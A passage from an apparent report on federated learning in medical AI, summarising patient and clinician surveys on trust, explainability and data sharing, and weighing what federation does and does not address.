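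The stronger argument for federation, which does not depend on persuasion, is that it can give similar results to pooled training where pooling is impossible. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* (2026) describes this as the main benefit of federated learning, and accepts that pooled training can give comparable results under ideal conditions. Where a law or a hospital's firm policy rules out pooling, the alternative to federation is to leave that hospital out, so even a small gain in accuracy from including it may justify the effort.

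### What patients and clinicians want from medical AI

Adoption also requires doctors who will use a model and patients who will tolerate it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of these patients, 57.6% had a positive view of AI in medicine. About 70% preferred AI that can explain its results, and 73% wanted a doctor to lead the decisions, even if this made them slightly less accurate. Only 42% trusted AI to give accurate information about how they would respond to a treatment.

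Among people who rated their health lowest, 29% had a rather negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 5% of those in very good health. The 29% figure is imprecise because that group had only 199 people, but these are the patients whom medical AI is most likely to affect. The survey also relied on whoever picked up a questionnaire, about half of them in radiology departments, so its results can't be generalized to all patients.

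The questions covered costs, data security, contact with doctors and the fear that AI would replace doctors, but not where a model was trained. Federation might ease the worry about data security, but it does not keep a doctor in charge or explain a result.

*Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* (Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of senior clinicians at 65 of the 75 sites in a British and Irish network for children's emergency care. Of those surveyed, 88% were willing to use machine learning to support decisions, but only 11% said their department did so. Unwillingness among doctors cannot explain such a large gap.

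Their answers suggest what stands in the way:

| View | Share of the 65 clinicians |
|---|---|
| Trust depends on the tool explaining itself | 86% |
| Concerned about computer systems and skilled staff | 68% |
| Concerned about bias | 62% |
| Concerned about accuracy | 57% |

Most of the clinicians in the same survey were willing to share data without federation. 86% were interested in both using and contributing to a shared repository that would pool anonymised records from many sites, and only 11 of the 65 were reluctant to share. A hospital's lawyers or managers can still refuse, but doctors' attitudes are evidently not the main reason that emergency departments' records remain separate.

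Where a model is trained therefore seems to matter little in itself to clinicians and patients, though neither survey asked about it directly. But it can affect things they do care about. A model trained at many hospitals may be more accurate for patients whom one hospital rarely sees. Federation also leaves each site with the software and prepared records to test the model on its own patients, as the members of the Cancer AI Alliance do. Doctors can then ask how well the model works in their own hospital, which is more useful to know than its average performance across 20 others.

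Other factors hinder acceptance. Federation can make a model's mistakes harder to explain, as the EXAM team found. Among the 52 departments in Leonard and colleagues' survey that had no machine learning tools, 69% blamed a shortage of skilled staff, which would also prevent them from helping to train a model.
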